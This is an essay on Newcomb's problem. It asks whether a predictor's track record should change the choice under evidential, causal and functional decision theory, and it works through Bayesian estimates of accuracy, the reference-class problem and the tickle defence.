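# Whether a predictor's track record should change what you choose in Newcomb's problem

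## Newcomb's problem and three theories of rational choice

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how people ought to choose when they are unsure how things will turn out. You face two boxes, and someone very good at predicting people has already decided how much money to put in one of them, based on what they expected you to do. William Newcomb, a theoretical physicist at the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory, devised the problem, and the Harvard philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed it in print in 1969. Philosophers still disagree about it because two rules of choice that seem harmless in everyday life give opposite answers.

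Newcomb's problem is compelling largely because of the predictor's track record. Few people would leave $1,000 behind because of a stranger's guess, but a predictor who has been right about nearly everyone so far is harder to ignore. Whether the record should change your choice depends partly on what makes an act rational, and the theories disagree about that.

### The boxes and the order of events

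One box is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You can take just the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing).

The predictor first examines you and forecasts your choice, then puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if the forecast is that you will one-box, or leaves it empty if the forecast is that you will two-box. You choose after this is done. You know these rules and that the predictor is rarely wrong, but you do not know the forecast.

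Authors describe the problem slightly differently. Both boxes were opaque in Nozick's original text, as Schmidtz and Wright note in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, but a visible $1,000 is easier to explain and doesn't change the problem's structure. Nozick also specified that the opaque box stays empty if the predictor expects you to leave the choice to chance, such as by tossing a coin. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, spells out conditions that most authors leave unstated. Nobody can alter the contents once the predictor has filled the box. You have ample time to think afterwards, which matters because any thinking you did beforehand might have influenced the prediction. You play a single game for your own winnings, with no reputation to build, and you care only about the money.

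| | The predictor expected one-boxing | The predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| You take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Nozick restated the two opposed arguments in a reply to *Scientific American* readers, printed in Martin Gardner's column *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974). The argument for taking one box is that such a skilled predictor has almost certainly foreseen your choice. If you take both boxes, you will therefore almost certainly find the opaque box empty and get only $1,000, whereas taking just the opaque box will almost certainly get you $1 million.

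The case for taking both boxes is that the million is already in the box or it is not, and nothing you do now will change that. If it is there, taking both boxes gets you $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. If it isn't, taking both gets you $1,000 instead of nothing, so you end up $1,000 better off either way.

The two-boxer fully expects to leave with only $1,000 and still thinks that taking both boxes is best. Nozick made this point to correct the many readers of the magazine who thought the two-boxer hopes to outwit the predictor. The two camps can therefore agree about what will probably happen, including the exact payoffs, and still disagree about what to do.

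### Dominance

The two-boxer relies on dominance. One act dominates another if it is better in every state of the world that the acts cannot affect. In *Why Take Both Boxes?*, Spencer and Wells show why the condition that the acts cannot affect the states is needed. A moviegoer has every reason to believe an extortionist who offers to leave her windshield alone for $10 and promises to smash it if she refuses. She should pay, because paying keeps the windshield whole and a new one costs $1,000. Someone who overlooked this condition would conclude that she should refuse, because she would rather have kept the $10 whether the windshield ends up whole or broken.

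In Newcomb's problem, the predictor has already filled the opaque box, so your choice cannot affect its contents, and two-boxing dominates one-boxing in the strict sense. Spencer and Wells call this stricter principle causal dominance. They think even this principle fails in some unusual cases, but they still take both boxes on other grounds.

Schmidtz and Wright draw a second table, with one column for "the predictor is correct" and one for "the predictor is mistaken". One-boxing now pays $1,000,000 or $0, and two-boxing pays $1,000 or $1,001,000, so neither choice is better in both columns. If the "correct" column has a 90% chance, one-boxing looks far better. But the forecast has already been made, so your choice determines whether it is correct. A two-boxer can fairly object that the options should be compared across states your choice cannot affect, so two-boxing's failure to come out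 ahead in both of these columns proves nothing.

### What each theory asks about an act

Many decision theorists hold that you should choose the act with the highest expected utility. An act's expected utility is calculated by multiplying what each possible outcome is worth to you by its probability, then adding the results. These theorists disagree about which probabilities to use.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that you should choose the act that would lead you to expect the best outcome if you learned you had done it. An act can therefore be favored merely because it is a sign of something good. In *Evidential Decision Theory*, Ahmed (2021) defends the view and recommends thinking about what your decisions reveal instead of what they cause. In the standard case, one-boxing is strong evidence that the opaque box is full, so an evidential decision theorist takes one box. With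 these payoffs, they would do so even if the predictor were only slightly more accurate than a coin toss.

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that you should choose the act you expect to bring about the best outcome, holding fixed what the act cannot affect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* contrasts an efficacious act, which promotes a good outcome, with an auspicious act, which is only a sign of one; when the two conflict, a causal decision theorist chooses the efficacious act. One-boxing is auspicious but does not add money to the opaque box, so a causal decision theorist takes both boxes, however accurate the predictor is.

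Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, expresses the difference between EDT and CDT compactly, using *A* for the act and *U* for the utility. Under EDT you pick the act *a* that maximises E(*U* | *A* = *a*), the average utility among people who in fact do *a*. Under CDT you pick the act that maximises E(*U*(*a*)), the average utility if an outside intervention made everyone do *a*. Both averages are your own estimates and may be wrong. Most people who in fact one-box find a million dollars. An intervention that made people one-box after the predictor had filled the boxes would not change the contents, and would cost each person $1,000.

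Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) proposed a third view in *Functional Decision Theory*. Under functional decision theory (FDT), you choose the output of your decision procedure that would lead to the best outcome, as if you were fixing that output wherever anyone runs or models the procedure. If the predictor made the forecast by working out how you reason, then the predictor has in effect already run your procedure, which presumably reached the same conclusion then as it does now. Yudkowsky and Soares call this link subjunctive dependence. A functional decision theorist who accepts it expects the opaque box to be probably full if the procedure outputs "one box" and probably empty if it outputs "both", and so takes one box.

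FDT gives the same verdict as EDT in Newcomb's problem, but the two theories differ in the smoking lesion case. Imagine that smoking is pleasant and harmless, but that a lesion causes both a love of smoking and lung cancer. Abstaining would be evidence that you don't have the lesion, so on the standard reading an evidential decision theorist abstains. Causal and functional decision theorists smoke, because abstaining would not remove the lesion and the lesion contains no model of how you make decisions. Yudkowsky and Soares consider FDT's main attraction to be that it agrees with EDT on Newcomb's problem and with CDT on the lesion.

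These are the usual verdicts, though a few philosophers dispute them. Spencer and Wells mention Ellery Eells, who argued that EDT leads to two-boxing, and Wolfgang Spohn, who argued that CDT leads to one-boxing.

Opinion on the choice remains divided. In *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, 39% of 1,071 philosophers endorse two boxes and 31% endorse one; among the 48 decision theorists, the figures are 73% and 21%. Of the first 148 magazine readers who wrote to Gardner to resolve the paradox, 89 favoured one box and 37 favoured both, while the rest proposed some form of cheating or rejected the set-up as impossible. These readers were not a random sample, but the gap between them and the specialists is wide.

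### Three questions about reliability

Everyone who presents the problem makes the predictor reliable, but they describe that reliability differently. Nozick wrote in 1969 of "enormous confidence" in the predictor and thought it crucial that success be almost certain. He presumed that everyone would take both boxes if the success rate were only 0.6. Neal, who collects many of these formulations, disagrees and thinks plenty of people would still take one. Later philosophers often use 90%. Neal lists J. Dmitri Gallow, Frank Arntzenius and Ahmed as examples, and notes that Ahmed and Huw Price used 95% in a joint paper. Schmidtz and Wright also use 90%, explaining that they are putting a number on Nozick's "enormous confidence" so they can calculate with it. Spencer and Wells give no number, but describe the predictor as "uncannily good" and say the chooser knows this.

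Yudkowsky's *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* (2008) gives the predictor a track record. The predictor is Omega, a superintelligence from another galaxy that has been right on all 100 observed occasions. Everyone who took both boxes found the opaque one empty, and everyone who took only the opaque box found a million dollars in it.

You can put a stipulated probability of 90% straight into a calculation, but with a run of 100 correct forecasts, you first have to estimate a probability from the data. The word "reliable" tends to cover three different things, which are useful to distinguish.

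**How accurate is the predictor?** Accuracy, written *R*, is the probability that the forecast matches the choice, given the choice. The condition matters because a predictor can have a high overall success rate and still be useless. If 90% of players one-box and the predictor always forecasts one-boxing, it is right about 90% of players but wrong about every two-boxer. The philosopher Isaac Levi complained in 1975 that descriptions of the problem often don't specify the accuracy for each choice. Neal, like most authors, takes *R* to be the same for one-boxers and two-boxers.

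Neal distinguishes the frequency that an outside observer would record from the probability that you, standing in front of the boxes, should assign. In his statement of the problem, your evidence for *R* is so strong that you ignore the possibility of error, and nothing you know about yourself gives you reason to expect a different result in your own case. Yudkowsky's version doesn't make these large assumptions, so you must infer what to expect in your own case from 100 games. The players in those games were also other people, at least if Omega follows the rule in Arbital's *Newcomb's Problem* and never plays with the same person more than once.

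A predictor could forecast your choice perfectly and never have put a dollar in any box. Its honesty, written *h*, is therefore distinct from its accuracy, and is the probability that it will do, or has done, what it says about the money. Yudkowsky and Soares's wording allows for this distinction, since their predictor has been correct 99% of the time in the past and "claims to have placed" the million according to the rule. Most authors simply assume honesty. In the LessWrong comments on MrHen's post *my fundamental question about omega*, JGWeissman treats the two as separate assumptions, saying that Omega predicts perfectly so that you can be certain of the forecasts and is perfectly honest so that you can be certain of the rules.

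A track record may be evidence of a predictor's accuracy, its honesty or both, depending on what people observed. Yudkowsky's 100 games are evidence of both, because the players opened the boxes and the payments matched the rule. Nozick's predictor built part of its record by correctly predicting your choices in other situations, which need not have involved any boxes. Those successes are evidence that its forecast is accurate, but not that anyone paid a million dollars.

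Suppose that *R* is close to 1, your evidence for it is excellent and clearly applies to you, and the predictor always pays as promised. An evidential decision theorist would take one box on that basis alone. A causal decision theorist could accept all of this and still take both boxes, since two-boxing yields $1,000 more whether the opaque box is full or empty. A functional decision theorist would also ask how the predictor manages to be right, because a forecast made by modelling your reasoning depends on that reasoning in a way that a lucky correlation does not.

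## What a run of correct predictions is evidence for

Omega, the predictor in *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, has been right 100 times out of 100. To use that record, you need to turn it into a probability for game 101. The standard tool is Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis *H* once you have seen some evidence *E*:

P(*H* | *E*) = P(*E* | *H*) × P(*H*) / P(*E*)

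P(*H*) is the prior, the probability you gave the hypothesis before seeing the evidence. P(*E* | *H*) is the likelihood, the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. P(*E*) is the overall probability of the evidence. It cancels out when you compare two hypotheses, so you only have to multiply the prior odds by the ratio of the likelihoods to get the posterior odds.

Suppose Omega either tosses a coin for each player or has a real skill that gets 99% of players right, and you start out thinking the coin is a million times more likely. Each correct forecast is about twice as probable under skill as under coin-tossing (0.99 against 0.5), so each one roughly doubles the odds in favour of skill. After 20 correct forecasts, the two hypotheses are about equally likely. After 100, the odds favour skill by more than 10²³ to 1. A miss would cut the odds on skill by a factor of 50.

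### From the record to the next prediction

Of course, 50% and 99% aren't the only accuracies a predictor could have. The rule of succession, which Pierre-Simon Laplace introduced in the 18th century, covers the whole range. If a predictor has been right *s* times in *n* games, the probability that it is right next time is

(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

The derivation starts with a uniform prior, which treats every accuracy *p* between 0 and 1 as equally likely. A record of *s* hits and *n* − *s* misses has a likelihood proportional to *p*^*s* (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *s*). Bayes' rule then gives a new distribution over *p* with average (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). For Omega's 100 out of 100, this is 101/102, or about 99.0%. For ten out of ten it is 11/12, or about 92%, and with no record it is 1/2.

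The result never reaches 1, however long the run. Neal leaves perfect predictors out of his analysis partly because it is hard to see how a player could be absolutely certain of facing one.

The uniform prior is a substantial assumption. It amounts to having already seen one hit and one miss, and it makes an accuracy between 98% and 99% just as likely as one between 50% and 51%. That seems generous to a stranger who claims to foresee people's choices. If you were instead 99.9% sure that the stranger was tossing a coin, and spread the remaining 0.1% evenly over all accuracies, ten correct forecasts out of ten would leave you only about 54% confident in the next one, compared with 92% under the uniform prior. After 100 out of 100, your initial scepticism would make almost no difference, and you would be 99.0% confident under either prior.

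The rule also assumes that the predictor is equally accurate in every game and that no game influences another. Laplace applied it to 5,000 years of sunrises and got odds of about 1.8 million to 1 that the sun would rise the next day. He added that the odds were far better for anyone who understood what makes it rise. Likewise, knowing how a predictor works should usually count for more than its tally of successes.

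### Success with one-boxers and success with two-boxers

A predictor who always makes the same forecast can still be right about nearly everyone, so a single accuracy figure may leave out the information you most need. The table compares such a predictor with a skilled one in a crowd of 9,900 two-boxers and 100 one-boxers.

| Predictor | One-boxers who find $1,000,000 | Two-boxers who find $1,000,000 | Correct forecasts |
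|---|---|---|---|
| Always forecasts two-boxing | 0 of 100 | 0 of 9,900 | 9,900 of 10,000 |
| Is right about 99% of each group | 99 of 100 | 99 of 9,900 | 9,900 of 10,000 |

The total numbers of correct predictions are the same, but only the skilled predictor's record links taking one box with finding the million. So you need to know the predictor's success rate for each choice separately.

This was the basis of the complaint by Levi (1978), in *Newcomb's many problems*, a paper that first appeared in 1975. As Neal reports the argument, Levi read "highly accurate" as meaning that the predictor is usually right overall. If *q* is the fraction of players who one-box, and *R*₁ and *R*₂ are the accuracies for one-boxers and two-boxers, then

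overall accuracy = *q* × *R*₁ + (1 − *q*) × *R*₂

If only 1% of players one-box, overall accuracy of 99% is compatible with any value of *R*₁ from 0 to 1. Evidential decision theory needs *R*₁ and *R*₂ separately, so Levi concluded that the problem as usually stated has no determinate solution. The difficulty is much smaller when players are evenly split, because overall accuracy of 99% then means *R*₁ is at least 98%.

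Neal replies that it is natural to stipulate a high accuracy for each choice, since the stipulation is meant to describe the predictor's skill and the mix of players is irrelevant. That works well in a thought experiment, but someone who knows only the predictor's overall accuracy still has to find out how accurate it is for each choice. They also shouldn't assume that real predictors are equally accurate for both groups. In one of Neal's examples, a predictor sorts people into two categories and forecasts the more common choice in each, so it correctly predicts the choices of 73% of one-boxers and 89% of two-boxers.

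Even a perfect record can be weak evidence of accuracy for one of the choices if few players made it. Omega's 100 games include both one-boxers and two-boxers, but Yudkowsky doesn't say how many of each. If there were 50 of each, applying the rule of succession to each group separately gives a 51/52 probability, or about 98%, that Omega predicts the next player in that group correctly. If there were 99 two-boxers and one one-boxer, the probability is 100/101 for two-boxers but only 2/3 for one-boxers.

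### Whether the problem describes one game or two

In *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, Wolpert and Benford (2010) go further and argue that people who disagree about how many boxes to take are playing different games, and that the problem doesn't specify which one is meant. Their argument uses two quantities, the forecast *g* and the choice *y*, and two imaginary players.

Fearful, who takes one box, thinks the predictor controls P(*g* | *y*), the probability of each forecast given each choice, while he controls only P(*y*), the probability of each choice. If the forecast always matches the choice, one-boxing pays $1,000,000 and two-boxing pays $1,000. Realist, who takes both boxes, thinks the predictor controls only P(*g*), the probability of each forecast. Realist can then set the probabilities of his choices freely, and they don't depend on the forecast, so taking both boxes is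 worth $1,000 more than taking one, whatever P(*g*) is.

Wolpert and Benford prove that these two pictures conflict. Suppose the predictor is right with some probability above 1/2 whichever choice you make, and you have some chance of making either choice. You must then be more likely to two-box when the forecast was two-boxing than when it was one-boxing, so your choice is not independent of the forecast, contrary to Realist's assumption. The conflict disappears only if you are certain to make one particular choice. Because the conflict arises at any accuracy above 1/2, they call the predictor's accuracy irrelevant, but it is irrelevant only to whether the two games are compatible. Accuracy still greatly affects how much Fearful should expect to win.

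Neal objects that Realist's game leaves out the defining feature of Newcomb's problem, a predictor with some skill. A two-boxer can accept that forecasts and choices are correlated while denying that the choice affects the forecast. Causal decision theory already separates these claims, because it evaluates each act using your unconditional probability that the box is full.

Neal seems to be right about this. Wolpert and Benford try to resolve the paradox without appealing to causality, and their model includes only the forecast and the choice. It therefore leaves out any common cause, such as a trait of the player that the predictor detects and that also shapes the player's decision. A common cause could make forecasts and choices match reliably without either influencing the other.

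Wolpert and Benford point out that the analysis of their model is the same if the "prediction" comes after the choice, or even if the predictor simply watches you choose. A table of forecasts and choices therefore cannot show that anyone predicted anything unless you also know how the predictor got the results.

### What else could produce a perfect record

A player who has seen only a predictor's record has to consider several explanations besides skill. Mackie (1977), in *Newcomb's Paradox and the Direction of Causation*, describes a "seer" who has been right about everyone who has played so far, and considers how this could have happened, including through psychological insight, coincidence, hypnosis, a hidden trapdoor and backward causation. He concludes that no conceivable situation fits everything people naturally take the problem to specify. Neal disagrees, at least for predictors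 who are good but not nearly perfect, and describes schemes that someone with enough money and few scruples could carry out today.

If 1,024 people each make ten yes-or-no forecasts by tossing a coin, on average one of them will get all ten right, and there is about a 63% chance that at least one will. If someone then introduces you to the winner, that record is poor evidence of skill, because you would probably have met someone with a perfect record even if none of the forecasters had any skill. The likelihood in Bayes' rule has to reflect how you came to hear of the record, as well as how hard it was to achieve.

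A contest of this kind couldn't explain 100 correct forecasts in a row, since it would need about 10³⁰ guessers. Hidden failures could easily explain it, because a coin-tosser who plays 200 games and reports only the correct guesses will have about 100 to report. Nozick (1969), in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*, leaves room for hidden failures when he writes that the being has never, "so far as you know", been wrong about your choices. The remedy is to pick the predictor first and count every game from then on. Under that test, the winner of the coin-tossing contest has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting the next ten right.

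A predictor who always forecasts the majority choice will be wrong as soon as a player makes the other one. A perfect record therefore rules out this strategy only if the players included both one-boxers and two-boxers. A predictor who guesses the majority choice within narrower groups, such as philosophy students, is harder to distinguish from one with insight into individuals.

Neal explains why even a predictor that hopes to become accurate might begin with fraud. To learn how people choose when they believe in it, the predictor has to convince them before it has any real successes. Neal suggests it could bribe people to pose as satisfied past players. He also describes a 1992 experiment in which the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky told participants that a program from MIT had been predicting choices with great success, when no such program existed.

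A longer run does nothing to remove this suspicion. Suppose you think there is one chance in a thousand that the games are staged, and one in a million that the predictor is 99% accurate. Staging starts out 1,000 times more likely than skill. After 100 correct forecasts out of 100, it is about 2,700 times more likely, because a fraudster can guarantee a perfect run, whereas a 99% accurate predictor has only a 37% chance of one. The run all but rules out luck, but it slightly strengthens the case for fraud over skill. It would help to recruit the players yourself, from people the predictor has had no chance to pay, and to watch them open the boxes.

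Mackie considers the possibility that the seer always puts the money in and removes it through a trapdoor if the player reaches for both boxes. This trick would produce a perfect record with any kind of player, so recruiting honest players would not expose it. It would also give a causal reasoner grounds to take one box, because the choice would affect whether the money is there. Omega flies away before anyone chooses, but a mechanism inside the box could still remove the money.

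You could check for a switch by having someone you trust watch the contents throughout. In his reply to readers in Gardner's column, Nozick imagines an opaque box that is transparent on the far side, with an observer who has been looking into it for a week. He used the example to question whether the contents could be unsettled until you open the box, but the same setup would also reveal a switch made through a trapdoor. If the observer's notes from before each choice match what the players find, nobody has moved the money.

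**Influence on the player.** The seer might instead fill the box first and then hypnotise the player into making the choice that fits. Watching the box would not reveal this. A third party could test for it by filling the box according to a coin toss and telling the seer what is in it. Knowing a player's psychology would not help the seer make the choice match the coin toss, so if players' choices still fit the contents, the seer is presumably steering them.

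**Backward causation.** Finally, the choice might cause the earlier prediction. Nozick excluded this in 1969, and most authors follow him. But several readers who wrote to Gardner thought that if anyone could realise the conditions of the problem, we might have to revise our belief that causes never come after their effects. William Newcomb thought this view faced a special difficulty. Suppose the predictor writes down a whole number, and you win the million only if the number is prime. Newcomb's objection was that your choice can't make a number prime. Nozick answered that it wouldn't have to, because a believer in backward causation would say that your choice affects which number the predictor wrote, not whether that number is prime.

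Nozick thought it would be useful to specify exactly what would reveal the direction of causation. One fairly demanding test would be to lock each forecast away with a third party and only then have the player choose with a physical randomising device. The test should use written forecasts instead of money, because under Nozick's rules the box stays empty for players who randomise. A predictor who relies on reading people's characters should then be right only about half the time. If the forecasts kept matching the choices, ordinary psychological skill could not be the explanation. The device might be rigged, someone might have tampered with the forecasts, or there might be backward influence. Neal also allows that a predictor able to simulate the player and the room in enough detail might foresee the fall of a coin.

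## Whether the record applies to the person now choosing

Suppose you have ruled out luck, fraud and trapdoors, and you accept that the predictor has been right about 90% of past one-boxers and 90% of past two-boxers. You may be younger than those people or know more decision theory, and the predictor might be more or less accurate with people like you than with people in general.

Deciding whether the record applies to you is an instance of the reference-class problem. Your reference class is the group of past choosers whose results you take to apply to yourself, but you belong to many groups at once. If the predictor has been right about 90% of everyone but only 60% of Parisians, a Parisian should presumably use 60%. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended the narrowest class for which you have reliable statistics. This advice is sensible but soon stops helping, because a narrower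 class contains fewer past games and nobody exactly like you has ever played.

### What has to be true of you

Neal deals with this by making it a condition of a genuine Newcomb problem that the difficulty doesn't arise. Let *B* stand for everything you know that could bear on how predictable you are. The condition is

P(correct | you take one box, *B*) = P(correct | you take both boxes, *B*) = *R*

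The accuracy that an outside observer would calculate from past games must also be the right probability for you, whichever act you choose, given everything else you know (*B*). *B* includes where you live, whether you hated your decision theory course, and how your deliberations are going so far. Ahmed's *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014) contains a similar condition, that nobody facing the problem has evidence that relevantly distinguishes them from everyone else who ever faces it.

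An evidential decision theorist needs the record to apply to the person now choosing. In evidential decision theory, you use the probability of a full box given your act *and* the rest of your evidence, so you can use the predictor's published accuracy only if the rest of your evidence makes no difference to that probability.

It is easier to believe that the record applies to you when the predictor is extremely accurate. At 90% accuracy, the predictor was wrong about one in ten of the people who chose as you are about to choose. Those errors might be random, but they might also all involve one unusual kind of person, and you might be that kind. The predictor could even have tossed a coin for a fifth of these people, if it was right about all the others. At 99.99%, a group that the predictor always gets wrong can make up at most one in 10,000 of them, and a group for which it tosses a coin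 at most one in 5,000. It would be bold to assume that you belong to a group that small, but someone who has had a very rare brain operation could still reasonably wonder whether the figure applies to them.

### The philosophy student on the game show

*The philosopher's paradox* (Viger, Hoefer and Viger 2019) describes a fictional game show whose oracle, Cassandra, is right 99% of the time. The first contestant, a working single parent of three, takes one box because most people who do so win the million, and she wins it too. The second is a graduate student in philosophy, which is the only thing Cassandra asked her about. The student reasons that the money is either there or not, takes both boxes and finds the opaque one empty. She leaves with $1,000, muttering that she would otherwise have got nothing.

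Viger and colleagues argue for one-boxing on the grounds that a rational person's beliefs, desires and decisions cohere over time, so her psychological make-up causes both the forecast and the choice. They compare this to a golf swing. The follow-through comes after the ball has gone, but a golfer who plans to stop at the moment of contact will keep hitting bad shots, because the two halves of the swing are parts of one movement.

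Neal points out that the student can work out what is in the box. She knows that Cassandra asked her only one question, and she knows what philosophy students tend to do, because her classmates have just scoffed at the first contestant for leaving $1,000 on the table. Cassandra must have expected her to take both boxes and left the opaque one empty. Cassandra may well be right about 99% of contestants, but if this student took only one box, the forecast would almost certainly be wrong. Her muttered remark is correct, because her situation is practically the same as seeing inside the box, and most evidential decision theorists, like most causal ones, would then take the $1,000.

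Neal tries to repair the story by supposing that the student has just arrived from a career in military intelligence and has never heard her classmates discuss the problem. She could then learn something from her choice about how philosophy students choose, and so about what Cassandra predicted. But if she thinks her background makes her unlike the other students, she again can't infer the prediction from her choice, because Cassandra could be right about 99% of philosophy students and have no idea what a former intelligence officer will do.

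The golf analogy depends on Cassandra's forecast responding to how this contestant thinks. Cassandra could learn very little about that from a single question about the contestant's occupation, so the analogy would fit better if she had conducted a proper interview.

### A predictor who sorts people into groups

Neal describes a precise version of Cassandra's method. The predictor sorts people into groups, knows how often each group takes one box, and forecasts accordingly. In his simplest example, 80% of people belong to a group in which 5% take one box, and 20% belong to a group in which 55% do. For 10,000 people, the numbers are as follows.

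| Group | People | One-boxers | Two-boxers | Chance that the predictor forecasts one-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger | 8,000 | 400 | 7,600 | 13.9% |
| Smaller | 2,000 | 1,100 | 900 | 100% |

The last column needs some explanation. A predictor who always forecast the more common choice in each group would be less accurate for one-boxers than for two-boxers. To be equally accurate for both, it has to forecast partly at random. Let *w* be a group's share of the population, *q* the fraction of the group who take one box, and *p* the chance that the predictor forecasts one-boxing for a member of it. Adding over the groups, the two accuracies are

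*R*₁ = Σ *pqw* / Σ *qw*  and  *R*₂ = Σ (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)*w* / Σ (1 − *q*)*w*

The highest accuracy the predictor can have on one-boxers and two-boxers equally is 77.0%, which it reaches with the chances in the table. It is right about all 1,100 one-boxers in the smaller group and 55 of the 400 in the larger, which is 77% of the 1,500 one-boxers. It is wrong about all 900 two-boxers in the smaller group but right about roughly 6,547 of the 7,600 in the larger, which is 77% of the 8,500 two-boxers.

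If you know that you are in the larger group and you know the predictor's rule, the chance that your opaque box is full is 13.9% whether you take one box or both. The predictor in effect filled the box at random, with odds that depended only on your group, so your choice is no evidence of whether it is full. The 77% record no longer matters, and even an evidential decision theorist would take the extra $1,000. The same reasoning applies in the smaller group, where the box is certain to be full.

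If you don't know your group, the record applies to you in full, because your choice is a clue about which group you are in. Before choosing, you have a 20% chance of being in the smaller group. If you take one box, that rises to 1,100 out of 1,500, or about 73%, and everyone in that group has a full box. There is also a 27% chance that you are in the larger group, which has a 13.9% chance of a full box, so your overall chance of a full box is 77%. The same calculation for two-boxing gives a 77% chance that the box is empty. You would normally know your group if the predictor used age or height, but you could easily not know it if the predictor used brain volume or a gene variant.

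You don't need to know the groups' sizes, their habits or the forecasting rule for this to work, because every combination of these that is compatible with the predictor's accuracy gives the same 77%.

Many people would be somewhere in between. They might know which group they were in and how large each group was, but have little idea how often either one takes one box. Neal models this for a predictor with an accuracy of 0.7. You treat all pairs of one-boxing rates as equally likely, then discard the pairs that would make an accuracy of 0.7 impossible. Your own choice is then a sample of one from your group, so taking one box makes it more likely that your group tends to take one box, and therefore that the predictor expected you to do so.

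With groups of 80% and 20%, the probability that the forecast about you is right is 0.717 if you are in the larger group and 0.631 if you are in the smaller, whichever act you choose. The average, weighted by group size, is still 0.7. The larger group supplies most of the record, so the predictor can do noticeably worse with the smaller group without much effect on its overall accuracy. If the groups are the same size, the probability is exactly 0.7 for everyone, because nothing distinguishes one group from the other.

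These results depend on your initial assumptions. Neal also considers the case where you initially expect about 28% of the larger group and 40% of the smaller to take one box. If you are in the smaller group, the forecast then has a 0.769 chance of being right if you take one box, but only a 0.287 chance if you take both. With just two groups, a predictor can't reach 0.7 accuracy unless it mostly forecasts one-boxing for one group and mostly two-boxing for the other. If you already suspect that the larger group mostly takes both boxes, you will infer that the predictor expects the smaller group to take one. Your opaque box is therefore probably full whatever you do, with a chance of about 77% if you take one box and 71% if you take both. Your choice is still evidence about the contents, but much weaker evidence than you would expect from the predictor's record.

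### What you know and the predictor does not

You also know things about yourself that no predictor of this kind could discover. Neal's examples include whether you have read Nozick's 1969 paper and whether you developed a headache while thinking about the boxes. He adds a private trait like these to the model, keeping *R* = 0.7 but making the predictor's two groups equal in size. The forecast about you then has a 0.735 chance of being right if 80% of people share your version of the trait, and a 0.562 chance if 20% do. For a trait that splits people 60 to 40, the chance is 0.725 if you are in the majority and 0.662 if you are in the minority.

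If you are unusual, the predictor's record is weaker evidence about you, since its statistics come mainly from people who are not like you. But a 0.562 chance of a correct prediction is still better than a coin toss, and with the standard payoffs that is enough for an evidential decision theorist to take one box.

Real people know thousands of such things about themselves, and nobody could carry out the full calculation. Neal considers this private knowledge the biggest threat to his condition. You might think that growing up with fringe religious beliefs affected how you reason, or you might come up with a new argument for taking both boxes that seems brilliant and doubt that any predictor could have anticipated it. Neal suggests that the predictor could use narrow groups, in which your peculiarities might be common, or could refuse to reveal what its groups are. Keeping the groups secret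 would probably work, but only because you would then have no particular reason to think that the record doesn't apply to you.

Knowing your own plans can do more to undermine the record's relevance to you. Suppose half of all players use a random device that selects one box with probability 0.8, and the other half use one that selects it with probability 0.2. (Neal, unlike Nozick, allows players to randomise.) The predictor can tell perfectly which device each player will use but can't foresee the result, so it forecasts the likelier choice and is right 80% of the time. If you have settled on the first device, you know the predictor expected you to take one box and put the million in. If the device then tells you to take both, you have no reason to expect an empty box. For most people, taking both boxes is evidence that the million is missing, because it suggests they used the second device,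 but you already know you used the first.

### The smoking lesion and the tickle defence

Some evidential decision theorists think that ordinary desires work much the same way. They usually illustrate this with the smoking lesion, which causes both a love of smoking and lung cancer. Yudkowsky and Soares trace the case to the philosopher Brian Skyrms in 1980. Nozick had used a similar case in 1969, about a gene that causes both a horrible disease and a preference for an academic career.

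In Ahmed's version, Susan is deciding whether to smoke. Among people with the lesion, smokers and non-smokers are equally likely to get cancer, and the same is true among people without it. Almost everyone agrees that she should smoke.

On a simple reading, evidential decision theory tells her to abstain, but that reading treats her as a random member of the population.

The tickle defence is that Susan has left out something she knows. The lesion presumably makes people smoke by giving them a craving, or "tickle", and Susan can tell whether she has one. Suppose that, out of 1,000 people, 200 crave cigarettes and 800 don't. Half of those with the craving will get lung cancer, compared with 1% of the rest. If 180 of the first group and 80 of the second smoke, about 35% of all smokers will get cancer but only about 2% of non-smokers. Among people with the craving, though, the figure is 50%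 for smokers and non-smokers alike. Once Susan has noticed her craving, smoking is no further evidence that she will get cancer. The statistics for the reference class that fits what she knows about herself therefore give her no reason not to smoke.

In the language of probability, the craving screens off the act from the cancer:

P(cancer | smokes, craving) = P(cancer | craving)

The simple reading is odd in any case, because if everyone knew about the lesion and abstained for fear of the bad news, there would be no smokers and hence no correlation. The smokers in the statistics must either not have known about the lesion or have reasoned differently, and either way it is doubtful that Susan should count herself as one of them.

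Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, gives an example of a tickle in Newcomb's problem, in which your left little finger tingles if and only if the predictor has put the million in the box. You would know from your finger whether the million was there, and your choice would give you no further evidence. Real people don't get this tingle, but Eells (1982), in *Rational Decision and Causality*, argues that a rational person always has something equivalent. He assumes that any common cause of the forecast and the choice can influence a rational person's choice only through their beliefs and desires. A person who knows their own beliefs and desires therefore already has all the evidence that the act could provide. Philosophers call this knowledge a metatickle.

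Eells concludes that evidential decision theory recommends taking both boxes, which he thinks is the correct choice anyway. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023) summarises the mistake Eells finds in the simple reading, which is to infer that the state of the world depends on the act because the two have a common cause.

Ahmed accepts the tickle defence for realistic medical cases but, as Weirich (2015) notes in a review of *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, still takes one box in Newcomb's problem. These positions are consistent because Ahmed stipulates that the chooser has no evidence that distinguishes them from other players, and a revealing inclination would be such evidence. Similarly, he thinks that someone who can feel the tickle isn't in a real smoking lesion case, or at least not one that could help to decide between the two theories.

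### Objections to the tickle defence

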